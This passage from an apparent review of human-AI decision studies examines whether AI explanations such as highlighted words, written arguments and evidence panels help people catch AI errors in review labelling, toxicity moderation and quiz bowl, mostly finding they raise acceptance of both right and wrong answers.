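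The study had 1,626 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 566 judged beer reviews, 552 judged book reviews and 508 answered law school admission questions. Participants had to label at least four of six practice reviews correctly to get in. The researchers then removed anyone who typically spent less than two seconds on a review or gave every review the same label. About 100 people remained in each condition. The article describes the 1,626 as recruits, of whom 84% passed these checks on the review tasks, but the condition sizes add up only if 1,626 is the number who remained. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the review data in *Beyond AI advice* and counted 88 people with one-answer highlights on beer reviews and 91 on book reviews.

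Every participant labelled the same 50 reviews in the same order, taking about 17 seconds on each. They saw the AI's answer from the start and learned after each decision whether they had been right. Each correct decision earned five cents. Accuracy above 90% earned another 50 cents, and accuracy above 95% earned a dollar instead. Someone who always copied the AI would have got 42 reviews right and earned $2.10. Someone who corrected four of the AI's errors and otherwise copied it would have got 46 right and earned $2.80. People therefore had a reason to look for errors, although rejecting a correct answer cost them as much as missing an error.

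### Average accuracy

On beer reviews, the groups scored as follows.

| | Accuracy | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.82 | 41 |
| AI alone | 0.84 | 42 |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 0.89 | 44.5 |
| The same, plus one-answer highlights | 0.88 | 44 |

Both teams did better than either people or the AI alone, so they reached complementary performance. The confidence-only team did so without highlights, and adding highlights did not significantly change accuracy (a one-point difference, p = .24).

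When there are only two labels, a team's lead over the AI equals the number of errors the person catches minus the number of right answers they reject. This lead averaged 2.5 answers in the confidence-only group and 2 with highlights. The AI made eight errors, so the largest possible lead was eight.

On book reviews, the confidence-only team scored 2.2% higher than people alone in relative terms. Berger and colleagues put people alone at 88%, which would put this team at about 90%. Highlights again made no significant difference (p = .22), and none of the study's other highlight designs significantly beat confidence alone.

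A non-significant result could also come from a study too small to detect a benefit. The re-analysis by Guo and colleagues is more informative because it gives intervals. They estimate that one-answer highlights changed accuracy by −1 percentage point on beer reviews (95% interval −2 to 0) and by +1 point on book reviews (95% interval 0 to 2). So a large benefit to average accuracy is unlikely on either set.

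People and the AI were less closely matched in accuracy than Bansal and colleagues had planned. In preliminary tests, unassisted people scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews, but in the main study they scored 82% and 88%. The AI scored 84%, so it was slightly better than its users on beer reviews and slightly worse on book reviews. This matters for the next result, because highlights had different effects on the two sets of reviews when the AI was wrong.

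### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

On beer reviews, one-answer highlights raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in the pilot. Since there were two labels, this means people accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

The averages allow a rough estimate of this effect. If acceptance of right answers rises by d points and acceptance of wrong answers by e points, accuracy changes by 0.84d − 0.16e. If d was one point, a one-point fall in accuracy means that e was about 11.5 points, or nearly one more missed error per person. Across Guo and colleagues' whole interval for the change in accuracy, e ranges from about 5 to 18 points. The value of d is assumed, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a one-point change in accuracy can go with a much larger loss of error-catching.

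Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong, people with one-answer highlights were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. If the 5% means percentage points, that is 0.4 more correct reviews per person, or 0.8 points of overall accuracy, which is close to the one-point gain that Guo and colleagues estimate for books.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the reason is how the errors of people and the AI overlapped. Most unassisted readers had correctly labelled most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so its mistakes were easy to see. Participants who saw these mistakes and got feedback after each review may have learned to rely on the AI less, despite the persuasive effect of the highlights. In written comments, 30% of the participants on book reviews said that they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews. One participant on book reviews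 had tried taking its advice and "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". A participant on beer reviews did the opposite after making several mistakes of their own: "I just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time."

Bansal and colleagues also write that the AI's errors correlated with human errors much more strongly on book reviews than on the other tasks. This can be true alongside what they say about easy mistakes, though it sounds like the reverse. According to Berger and colleagues, unassisted readers disagreed with the AI on 22% of book reviews. Readers were wrong on 12% and the AI on 16%. With two labels, both were wrong on (12 + 16 − 22)/2 = 3%. So readers working alone mislabelled roughly a fifth of the reviews that the AI got wrong (3 of 16 points) and about a tenth of those it got right (9 of 84). They correctly labelled most of the reviews it got wrong, but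 were still about twice as likely to make a mistake on those as on the others.

This also supplies the baseline for W: on book reviews, people would produce a W of about 19% without any AI.

The overlap of errors explains why highlights did little harm on book reviews, but it does not fully explain why they helped. The confidence-only group saw the same obvious mistakes and got the same feedback, so it should have become just as wary. Perhaps a highlight on an obviously wrong answer makes the mistake easier to notice. The one-answer highlights on book reviews were also the only ones in which Guo and colleagues found information beyond people's own decisions. The exception may also come from the small number of reviews, since a gain of five points over eight reviews could come from a single review on which the highlights changed the decisions of 40% of the readers.

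The split into right and wrong answers can also be described with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice that conflicts with a person's own judgement. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Then

discrimination d′ = z(R) − z(W)

bias c = −(z(R) + z(W))/2

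and a negative c means a tendency to accept. In the invented example from earlier (R up from 95% to 97%, W from 50% to 60%), the gap between the two rates shrinks, but d′ hardly moves, from 1.64 to 1.63, while c falls from −0.82 to −1.07. By this measure the highlights left people just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones and made them readier to accept both.

Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions with explanations, eight of them from these review experiments. They had thought that explanations might help people tell right answers from wrong ones and make them more inclined to accept the AI's answers, but found no clear trend in either. The beer result is therefore better evidence that highlights can raise acceptance of wrong answers than that they usually do.

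### Logic questions with written arguments

The third task used the 20 law school admission questions mentioned earlier, taken from a preparation book. Bansal and colleagues trained RoBERTa on logic questions from such exams. Its 65% accuracy was close to the 67% that people alone scored in preliminary tests.

The explanations on this task were short written arguments instead of highlights, because marking words in a question would not show why one argument contradicts another. The researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them condensed the book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences, then wrote a supporting argument in the same style for each wrong option. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants in the one-answer condition read a short argument for it that was written to sound plausible.

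Showing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 20.1% in relative terms over people working alone, a much larger gain than on book reviews. Adding the arguments again made no significant difference (p = .64), and the version that argued for only one answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. This task provides little evidence about highlights, but it suggests that the beer result is not limited to coloured words, since a written argument for a wrong answer had a similar effect.

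The incentives were weaker here too. Participants earned extra pay for accuracy above 30%, 50% and 85%, so someone who copied the AI throughout would have received the bonus for passing 50%.

### What participants said they did

After the main task, participants described in their own words how they used the information the AI provided. Two annotators categorized 409 of these answers, from all three tasks, and agreed on 93% of the answers they both categorized.

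Of the people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% (17 people) said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, which is what highlights are meant for. On the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues report that 17% of those who mentioned using highlights had checked the AI with them. On the law questions, only 2% of those who mentioned the arguments had done so, perhaps because reading and testing an argument takes more effort than glancing at marked words.

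A more common use was reading faster, reported by 27% of the people who mentioned the highlights on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews. One wrote, "I skimmed his highlighted words." A reader who did this with the invented beer review would miss the clause about pouring it out. The study measured the benefit of highlights only in accuracy, so whether people actually read faster is unknown.

The question was open-ended, so the 5% leaves out people who checked the AI but didn't think to mention it. The comments still show what people remembered doing, and few mentioned using highlights to look for errors.

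Of the 90 people who mentioned the AI's confidence, 27% used a simpler rule and distrusted the AI when its confidence fell below a threshold. That threshold averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews. The median confidence was about 89% on both sets, so someone who double-checked every review below that would have checked half the reviews, including seven of the eight the AI got wrong. People mentioned confidence just as often when they also had highlights, so the highlights do not seem to have replaced it.

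### Anchoring on the displayed answer

Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations for the results. The first is anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first information one receives. They cite a 2006 study by the psychologist Birte Englich and colleagues. According to the summary in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), experienced legal professionals in the study shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers, in one case numbers they produced themselves by throwing two dice.

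In the review experiment, the AI's answer was on the screen before people had read anything, and the highlights were on the review itself. Bansal and colleagues think this made independent reasoning almost impossible. They point out that on the review tasks, people more often described using the AI's answer as a starting point than as a check on their own. On the law questions, where the AI's answer and arguments were in a separate pane, people more often described using it as a check. The two kinds of task differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

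They did not vary when the answer appeared, so their data cannot test the idea directly. Anchoring alone also cannot explain the difference between the highlight and confidence-only groups, since both saw the answer first. Highlights would have to strengthen the anchor, for instance by drawing the reader's eyes to words that support the answer.

Later studies have varied the order. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of user reviews influenced people's opinions most when the summaries came first and when they were negative. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion at all. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found anchoring among experts in computational pathology, who made one estimate alone and then another with an AI's recommendation. Their final estimates gave slightly more weight to their own first judgement than to the AI's,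 and the AI's recommendation influenced them more under time pressure. Crowd workers paid by the task also have reason to hurry, which may make them easier to anchor.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, including the beer and book reviews, medical images and fake videos. The differences between their estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice without highlights raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points on cases the AI got right and lowered it by about 5 points on cases it got wrong. In several of these datasets, people answered once before seeing the advice, so these figures mix two procedures.

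As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer only after the person has given their own, or showing an explanation only when the two answers disagree. Both approaches save no time, because the person has to solve every case unaided.

Berger and colleagues tested a stricter form of independence by simulation, using the answers of people who had worked without the AI. One person and the AI each judge a case, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the gain on beer reviews was too small to matter in practice.

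However, the procedure was worse at catching errors. On the cases the AI got wrong, it scored about 12 points lower than people who saw the advice and 17 points lower than people working alone. It amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI, so when the AI is wrong, both people have to be right for the final answer to be correct. Its gains came from cases the AI got right, which were far more numerous. Keeping judgements independent can thus remove anchoring without improving error-catching, if the AI's answer still counts as a vote.

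### Highlights that convince

The second explanation is that highlighting software can find words to support almost any answer, which gives readers a reason to accept it whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to agree with someone who gives an explanation, even a wrong one. They argue that designers should look for explanations that let readers quickly see when the AI's reasoning is wrong, rather than for the most convincing ones. In one version of the experiment, a researcher picked the phrases by hand. Participants rated these phrases higher than the software's, but the hand-picked phrases did not make the teams significantly more accurate.

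The way the researchers chose LIME may have added to the problem. Judges had ranked it highest among the available methods, but they may well favour highlights that look sensible beside the answer. Highlights that look odd beside a wrong answer would be more useful for catching errors.

Raymond Fok, who had worked on the experiment, later developed this into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023). Fok argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A highlighted passage can let a reader verify an answer when one sentence settles the question. But in a mixed review, highlighted praise doesn't rule out a negative verdict in the last line, so the reader still has to read the whole review.

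Guo and colleagues disagree with the word "only". Information can help people decide well without verifying any particular answer, if it shows them when to use their own knowledge. A statement that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case does this, and so does a low confidence score. The participants who set themselves a threshold used the score this way.

### The limits of the design

All the evidence about wrong answers comes from eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven law questions. With a hundred people per condition, the estimates for these items are fairly precise, but they can't show how highlights would work on other errors. With a different eight reviews in each set, the beer and book results might have been reversed. Only one of the eight errors in each review set came with high confidence, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether highlights expose confident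 mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues had to choose unambiguous reviews to score the decisions, but this choice also favours readers who rely on the text alone. They tested one highlighting method, LIME, on one family of models, and they caution that the results may not carry over to high-stakes work by specialists, such as medical diagnosis. RoBERTa dates from 2019. Its age matters less for the error rate, which they fixed at 16% by choosing the reviews, than for which reviews it got wrong. A stronger model's remaining errors could be harder for readers to spot.

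The study also differed from ordinary use by giving participants feedback after every review. They could learn within a few minutes how far to trust the AI, and some who worked on the book reviews did. A content moderator, for example, may never find out which accepted answers were wrong, and would have to judge the AI's reliability without that feedback.

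## Toxic comments: fewer false alarms, more misses

In moderation, a false alarm harms the person whose harmless comment is taken down, while a miss harms the target of abuse that stays up. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested highlights on online comments and counted false alarms and misses separately. The highlights came from the hard-attention model they had built two years earlier.

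### An AI that was usually wrong

Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers asked people to predict what others would think. In August 2018 they recruited 108 crowd workers to rate 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages on a five-point scale from very toxic to very healthy. The comments were split into two sets of 48, and 54 workers rated each set. The researchers then sorted the comments into four levels by the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic": small minority (up to 25%), minority (up to 50%), majority (up to 75%) and large majority. Another 480 workers each guessed the levels of the comments in one set, earning $1.25 plus five cents for every correct guess.

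The model predicted the same four levels. It got the level right for 86% of ordinary Wikipedia comments, about 90% of which most raters had found harmless. To give people more errors to catch, Carton and colleagues drew 12 comments from each level for each set, six that the model had got right and six that it had got wrong.

This should have made the model 50% accurate, but the researchers had picked the comments using older labels, many of them from only about ten raters. By the new labels, the model was right on only 36 of the 96 comments (37.5%). The researchers had suspected that some of the old labels were noise. Relabelling also lowers a model's accuracy more than it raises it, because a changed label always makes a correct prediction wrong, but makes a wrong prediction correct only if it matches what the model predicted.

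People working alone were right 54.4% of the time, much more often than the model, so they could not gain accuracy just by agreeing with it more, as people in the hotel-review studies could. An explanation could help only if people using it corrected the model's errors more often than they rejected its correct predictions. The instructions also warned that the model was "not entirely reliable".

There were six conditions, with 80 people in each. Some people saw only the comment, some saw highlights but no prediction, and some saw the predicted level but no highlights. The other three groups saw the prediction with full, partial or keyword highlights. Full highlights marked every passage the hard-attention model relied on, and partial highlights marked only the most toxic of these. Keyword highlights marked single words that a linear classifier associated with toxicity, regardless of context.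 Carton and colleagues mention no confidence score, so the prediction alone is the baseline for judging the highlights.

### What the prediction did and what the highlights did

| | Right level | Same level as the model | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 37.5% | | 39.6% | 22.9% | |
| People alone | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
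| Prediction, no highlights | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction, full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction, partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction, keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Carton and colleagues call the "too low" column the false negative rate and the "too high" column the false positive rate. Both must be shares of all guesses, because in every row they add up to the error rate, apart from rounding. Usually, the false negative rate is a share of the toxic comments and the false positive rate is a share of the harmless ones. A miss in this study is any guess below the level the raters had set. Some misses would matter little to a moderator, such as guessing "majority" for a comment that a large majority found toxic.

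Seeing the model's prediction raised agreement with it to 53.5%, from 43.2% among people who never saw it and matched it only by coincidence (p < .001). Accuracy fell by about two points, which could easily be chance (p = .51). People who saw the prediction did better on comments the model got right and worse on comments it got wrong. Carton and colleagues conclude that when people rejected the model's advice, it was as likely to be good as bad.

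Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither agreement with the AI nor accuracy (both p = .96). On beer reviews, highlights had led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. On toxic comments, showing the prediction was enough to have this effect. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so they could have missed a smaller one, but the measured difference was only a tenth of a point.

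With highlights, people tended to agree with the model less when it predicted toxicity and more when it predicted none, a difference that the overall agreement figure obscures. Carton and colleagues show this in a chart but don't report a statistical test of it.

The trade-off of fewer false alarms for more misses is well supported only for highlights shown without a prediction. People who saw these highlights guessed too low more often than people working alone (35.3% against 27.6%, p = .004) and too high less often (13.3% against 17.9%, p = .034). Over 48 comments, that is nearly four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates per person. When people also saw the prediction, highlights shifted both error rates in the same directions, but the differences could be due to chance (p = .39 and p = .29).

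### The neglect of unmarked text

Carton and colleagues think that people focused on the marked passages and gave too little thought to the rest, which sometimes contained toxicity. An invented comment might read, "Nice edit, genius. Your whole family should be banned from owning a keyboard, and from this country." If the interface marks only "genius", a reader who judges that word alone sees mild sarcasm and may rate the comment as harmless. Focusing on the marked passages would also reduce false alarms, because a reader who looks closely at one marked phrase can often see that it is not so bad in context.

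The model also marked little or nothing when it predicted low toxicity, so people could take a lack of marks to mean that it had found nothing toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people questioned the marks they saw but were less inclined to question their absence. This fits the agreement figures and is a particular problem for veiled abuse, where Dhara and Sheth found no single hostile word for software to mark.

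Neglect of the unmarked text seems to explain people's underestimates better than the idea that they followed the model, although the researchers did not track what people read. The model guessed below the raters' level 39.6% of the time on this sample and above it 22.9% of the time, so people may have taken the lack of marks as a low prediction and followed it. But then their guesses should have matched the model's more often than those of people alone, and the rates were nearly the same (43.6% and 43.2%). Of the two hard-attention versions, the partial highlights left more text unmarked and went with slightly more underestimates, as neglect would predict, but the difference was not significant.

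In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers sort research abstracts and Amazon reviews, for example by whether a review was about a book. They varied the share of documents with useful highlights from none to all. Highlights reduced the effort of classifying but did not improve accuracy, and poor highlights could lower it. The workers saw no suggested answer, so anchoring on an AI's answer cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The highlights themselves must have drawn workers' attention away from relevant text or towards irrelevant text.

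### Why keyword highlights did as well

The keyword highlights came from a much cruder method than the full highlights. In the researchers' earlier comparison, a linear classifier missed most of the words that students marked as attacks. In the new experiment, the keyword highlights did not come from the model whose prediction appeared beside them. Yet people who saw them were about as accurate, as fast and as likely to agree with the model as people who saw the full highlights.

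Part of the reason is that the model predicted roughly half of the comments were not toxic, and all three kinds of highlight marked little or nothing in those comments. The groups therefore saw nearly the same screen half the time. Carton and colleagues say that a proper comparison would need comments chosen to show differences between the methods.

They also suggest that the hard part is predicting whether 40% or 60% of people will call a comment toxic, not finding the offensive words, since a reader can spot "morons" without help. Neither a single marked word nor a complete set of marked phrases helps much with that prediction. This seems the more important reason. It implies that better marking would not have raised accuracy on this task, though it might on one where the offensive words are hard to find in a long text.

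Carton and colleagues conclude that dictionary methods can do as well as neural networks if they catch as much of the relevant text as possible. They highlighted toxic words without shading and did not mark words that counted against toxicity, and they acknowledge that a more informative display might have helped. Their participants were also untrained and saw each comment without the conversation around it.

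### Written explanations of what a post implies

If a veiled insult has no word to highlight, an interface can explain the insult instead. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers a short note naming the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. For a remark that a woman should get one of the boys to carry something heavy, the note explains that the remark implies women are physically weak. For a harmless post full of swearing, the note might describe the post as using profanity without prejudice.

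The 454 participants each judged the same 30 posts, choosing one of four actions ranging from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic in ways readers could overlook, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The notes came either from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, or from two of the researchers. Other participants saw only the name of the targeted group.

| | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All posts | Median seconds per post |
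|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% | 14.6 |
| Machine-written note | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 15.0 |
| Expert-written note | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 14.9 |

Expert notes raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the harmless ones that looked toxic. Machine notes raised it by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones, so they made no difference overall. Both kinds of note slowed people down by about 40%. Zhang and colleagues defend the slowdown because they wanted people to think harder about each post.

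The expert notes were always right, so they were like notes from an AI that makes no mistakes. The gain in the group that saw them shows that people can use good advice, but not whether they would catch bad advice. The machine notes suggest that they often would not. GPT-3.5 was right about only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. It described a joke implying that people from Alabama marry their relatives as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who saw that note, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of people who saw no note. A confident statement that nothing is wrong seems to have had much the same effect as the lack of marks in the Wikipedia experiment. Zhang and colleagues add that GPT-4, released in 2023, was right about 80% of the subtly toxic posts, so newer models should mislead people less often.

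In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write arguments for either verdict on 100 tweets, regardless of whether the tweets were hateful. Raters scored each tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). An argument that a harmless tweet was hateful raised its average score from 3.16 to 3.64, and an argument that a hateful tweet was harmless lowered its average score from 3.96 to 3.57. When raters saw short arguments for both verdicts side by side, the scores hardly changed.

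Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure is probably too high, because some verdicts would have differed between two groups of raters even without explanations. Each verdict was the majority vote of only three raters, each version of the survey had different raters, and the original annotators had disagreed on half the tweets.

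In a more recent experiment, written cues improved people's accuracy but a strong model's prediction did not. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a small language model to list signs of toxicity that an existing recommendation had overlooked. They asked 232 people to judge 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot, and showed everyone a recommendation from one demographic group of human annotators. With that alone, people were 49.8% accurate, which is about chance. Adding a strong model's prediction left them at 48.2%, while adding the list of overlooked signs raised them to 60.9% (95% interval 56.7% to 65.1%). These figures don't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong recommendations. The list differs usefully from a highlight because the software chose each item for what it added to the recommendation, whereas a highlight usually only repeats the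 grounds for an answer.

### Highlights and the strain of reading hate speech

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, compared highlights with counterfactuals, which are edited versions of a text that the model would classify differently. They showed 283 crowd workers 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, six of them correctly. One group saw LIME highlights, another saw counterfactuals, and a third saw no explanation.

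People with highlights were 47.6% accurate and people with counterfactuals 46.5%. Someone who accepted every flag would have scored 50%. The paper reports the difference between the two groups as significant (p = .022) and about a third of a standard deviation, but its printed averages and spreads imply only about a tenth, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy from highlights over no explanation.

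Highlights made the work less unpleasant. Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, before and after the task. Their total rose by 1.7 points with highlights and by 3.4 without any explanation (p = .033). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the few marked words without taking in the whole sentence. Carton and colleagues blame the same habit for missed toxicity. The classifier had flagged every tweet in this experiment, so the results cannot show how the habit affects people's ability to catch toxic tweets that the classifier missed.

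*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite approach, making offensive words less prominent. Software covered the name of the targeted group and paraphrased the offensive words, and some participants could click to see the originals. The 80 participants played moderators for a fictional news site. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% with or without the altered text, and people who saw paraphrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. The altered text did not leave people less tired or in a better mood, although in interviews they described the system as a buffer. With about 20 people per group, the small gain in catching hate speech is weak evidence, but there is no sign that people need the offensive words pointed out to them.

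### Seconds per post, and professional moderators

The clearest benefit of highlights in the Wikipedia experiment was speed. Showing the prediction slowed people from 10.16 to 11.87 seconds per comment (p = .045), presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view. Adding full highlights cut this by 16% to 9.95 seconds (p = .032), but that only cancelled the delay the prediction had caused. People with no AI were nearly as fast, and they had the highest accuracy and the fewest underestimates of any group. Carton and colleagues advise that when time isn't a factor, leaving out explanations may be better, because people then have to work through their disagreements with the model.

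Time matters on large platforms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated how many reviewers it would take to act on hateful tweets soon after posting. With the platform's reported staffing, reviewers could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese stayed effectively unmoderated.

Most of these experiments used crowd workers, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with highlighted phrases tagged by role. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, "immigrants" would be tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

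The moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. Tagged highlights saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which would come to about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. The rule text saved no time. Nine of the moderators became significantly faster with the tags, thirteen showed no clear change and three became slower. All three had started the study with the tagged posts, so they may have needed time to get used to the material.

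Accuracy did not change significantly, even when the explanations were wrong. In each batch of 800, 80 posts broke no rule but carried an explanation suggesting that they did. Another 80 did break a rule, but the researchers had removed one correct tag and added a false one. This second group comes close to testing whether moderators neglect unmarked evidence, and they seem not to have neglected it. Most moderators (84%) preferred having the tags, but they stressed that they used them as a guide and still read the post for context.

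This is the best evidence that highlights can save time without reducing accuracy, but it has two limits. First, the tags came from human annotators, because the best available tagging software scored only 53% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing tags. The moderators saw correct tags on 80% of the posts, so they had better explanations than a real system could have given them at the time. Second, the researchers told moderators that every post had been reported as potentially harmful. The study therefore cannot show whether moderators would notice abuse in comments the software had not flagged, the cases where people in the Wikipedia experiment seemed least inclined to question the model.

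Evidence from live moderation is harder to interpret. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a pilot in a real review queue, where help from a large language model made the use of reviewers' time 41.5% more efficient and raised precision and recall by 9 to 11 percentage points. The proposed forms of help included filtering out harmless comments before anyone read them and pointing out reviewers' likely mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from showing reviewers explanations.

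## Quiz bowl: earlier answers from novices and experts

In quiz bowl, a trivia game popular in schools and colleges, players get the text one word at a time and choose when to answer, so the timing of their answers shows how soon they are willing to trust an AI. When people judge a review or comment, they see the whole text at once, so their responses show whether they accepted the AI's answer but little about how much of the text they weighed first.

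### The rules, and what the timing shows

A question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, running from obscure to easy. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example whose answer is *The Magic Flute*. It opens with a role that the librettist played at the premiere, and ends by asking for a Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Any player can interrupt with a buzzer, and must then answer. A right answer earns 10 points. A player who gives a wrong answer before the end of the question loses 5 points and cannot try again, while the opponents can wait for easier clues.

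A player without opponents gains points on average by answering early only if the chance p of being right satisfies 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, so p must be above one third. Opponents complicate this, because they may answer first if the player waits and can win the 10 points if the player is wrong. In a large collection of online games, the average player answered after seeing 65% of the question and was right about 60% of the time.

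Suppose an AI suggests an answer after the first clue. One player gives that answer immediately, and another waits for a clue that confirms it. Both are right, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them, but the first player relied on the AI much more. An early answer can also come from the player's own knowledge, so the comparison with unaided players matters here too.

### Three aids in eight combinations

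Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, paired players with an AI and let the player decide when to answer and what to say. They collected 160 questions that no player had seen. The AI was a search engine that compared the words revealed so far with Wikipedia pages and old quiz bowl questions, took its guess from the best match, and updated that guess every four words. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose it because it did at least as well on this game as the neural networks of the time and its guesses are easier to explain.

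The interface could show three aids:

- a list of the AI's top ten guesses, each with a matching score
- evidence, meaning snippets from the documents that best supported the top guess
- highlights on the words in the question that matched those documents, and on the same words in the evidence if it was showing

A large gap between the top two scores usually meant a confident guess, although the scores were not probabilities. Each of the three aids could be on or off, which gave eight combinations. The software drew a new combination for each player on each question, favouring those the player had seen least. Each player's results with an aid could therefore be compared with their results without it.

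The researchers recruited 40 quiz bowl enthusiasts from an online forum and 40 novices from Mechanical Turk. The experts played against one another, often with different aids on the same question, and could win prizes for finishing the set. The novices played alone and had to answer at least 20 questions and end with a positive score, which seven right answers out of 20 would guarantee. After the researchers dropped people who had answered very few questions, 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600 remained. Seven of the experts answered all 160 questions, which made up 1,120 answers, more than half of the expert data.

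The design had no confidence-only baseline; the closest condition showed the list of guesses without the other aids. Players also did not always see the AI's guess. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022), a later study of software that learns which aid to show, kept the guess on screen throughout and described this as a change. So in the 2019 experiment, players given only highlights seem to have seen marked words in the question without the answer those words supported. The evidence panel did name the answer, so its measured effect includes the effect of learning the AI's guess.

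### Which aids improved accuracy

Feng and Boyd-Graber used a linear regression to separate the effect of the aids from differences in player skill and question difficulty. The model predicted whether an answer was right from the player, the question, the combination of aids and how far into the question the player answered. For experts, it also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the most accurate one.

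Highlights and evidence each improved accuracy for both novices and experts. Of the single aids, highlights helped experts most and evidence helped novices most. Showing highlights and evidence together improved experts' accuracy by more than the sum of the two effects, but novices got no such extra gain. Novices did worse with evidence and the list of guesses together than the separate effects of the two would predict.

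Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that novices had too much to take in, whereas experts know when they can safely look away from the question. The content of each aid may matter as much. A highlighted "Kisangani" can help someone who knows the rivers of Africa recall the answer, but it means very little to a novice. An evidence panel headed "Congo River" gives the novice an answer to type in.

The regression also holds the moment of answering fixed, so it can show an accuracy gain even when a player's accuracy falls. Without help, a player might be right 50% of the time halfway through a question and 70% of the time three quarters of the way through. If highlights raise the halfway figure to 60% and lead the player to answer then instead of waiting, the regression would show a gain of 10 points, although the player's accuracy has dropped from 70% to 60%. Answering earlier could still be good play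 against opponents, but the novices had none, so if this happened to them, they lost accuracy without gaining anything.

The ranking of aids for novices is also uncertain. Novices gave 600 answers, or about 75 per combination, and the model had to estimate roughly 200 terms from them. With 75 answers each and accuracy near 50%, two combinations would have to differ by about 16 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Experts gave about 250 answers per combination, so a difference of about nine points would be enough. The expert ranking has some further support, because the software that chose aids for experts in the 2022 study came to rank highlights first, then evidence, then the list of guesses.

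### Earlier answers

Without any aids, novices answered much later than experts. With aids, they answered at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Both groups answered earlier with highlights than with any other aid.

Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much and played too aggressively for their skill. The aids helped novices give right answers sooner, but also led them to answer too early when the AI's guess was wrong, especially near the start of a question. Experts gave more right answers early without becoming significantly more aggressive. The researchers think experts could ignore bad suggestions.

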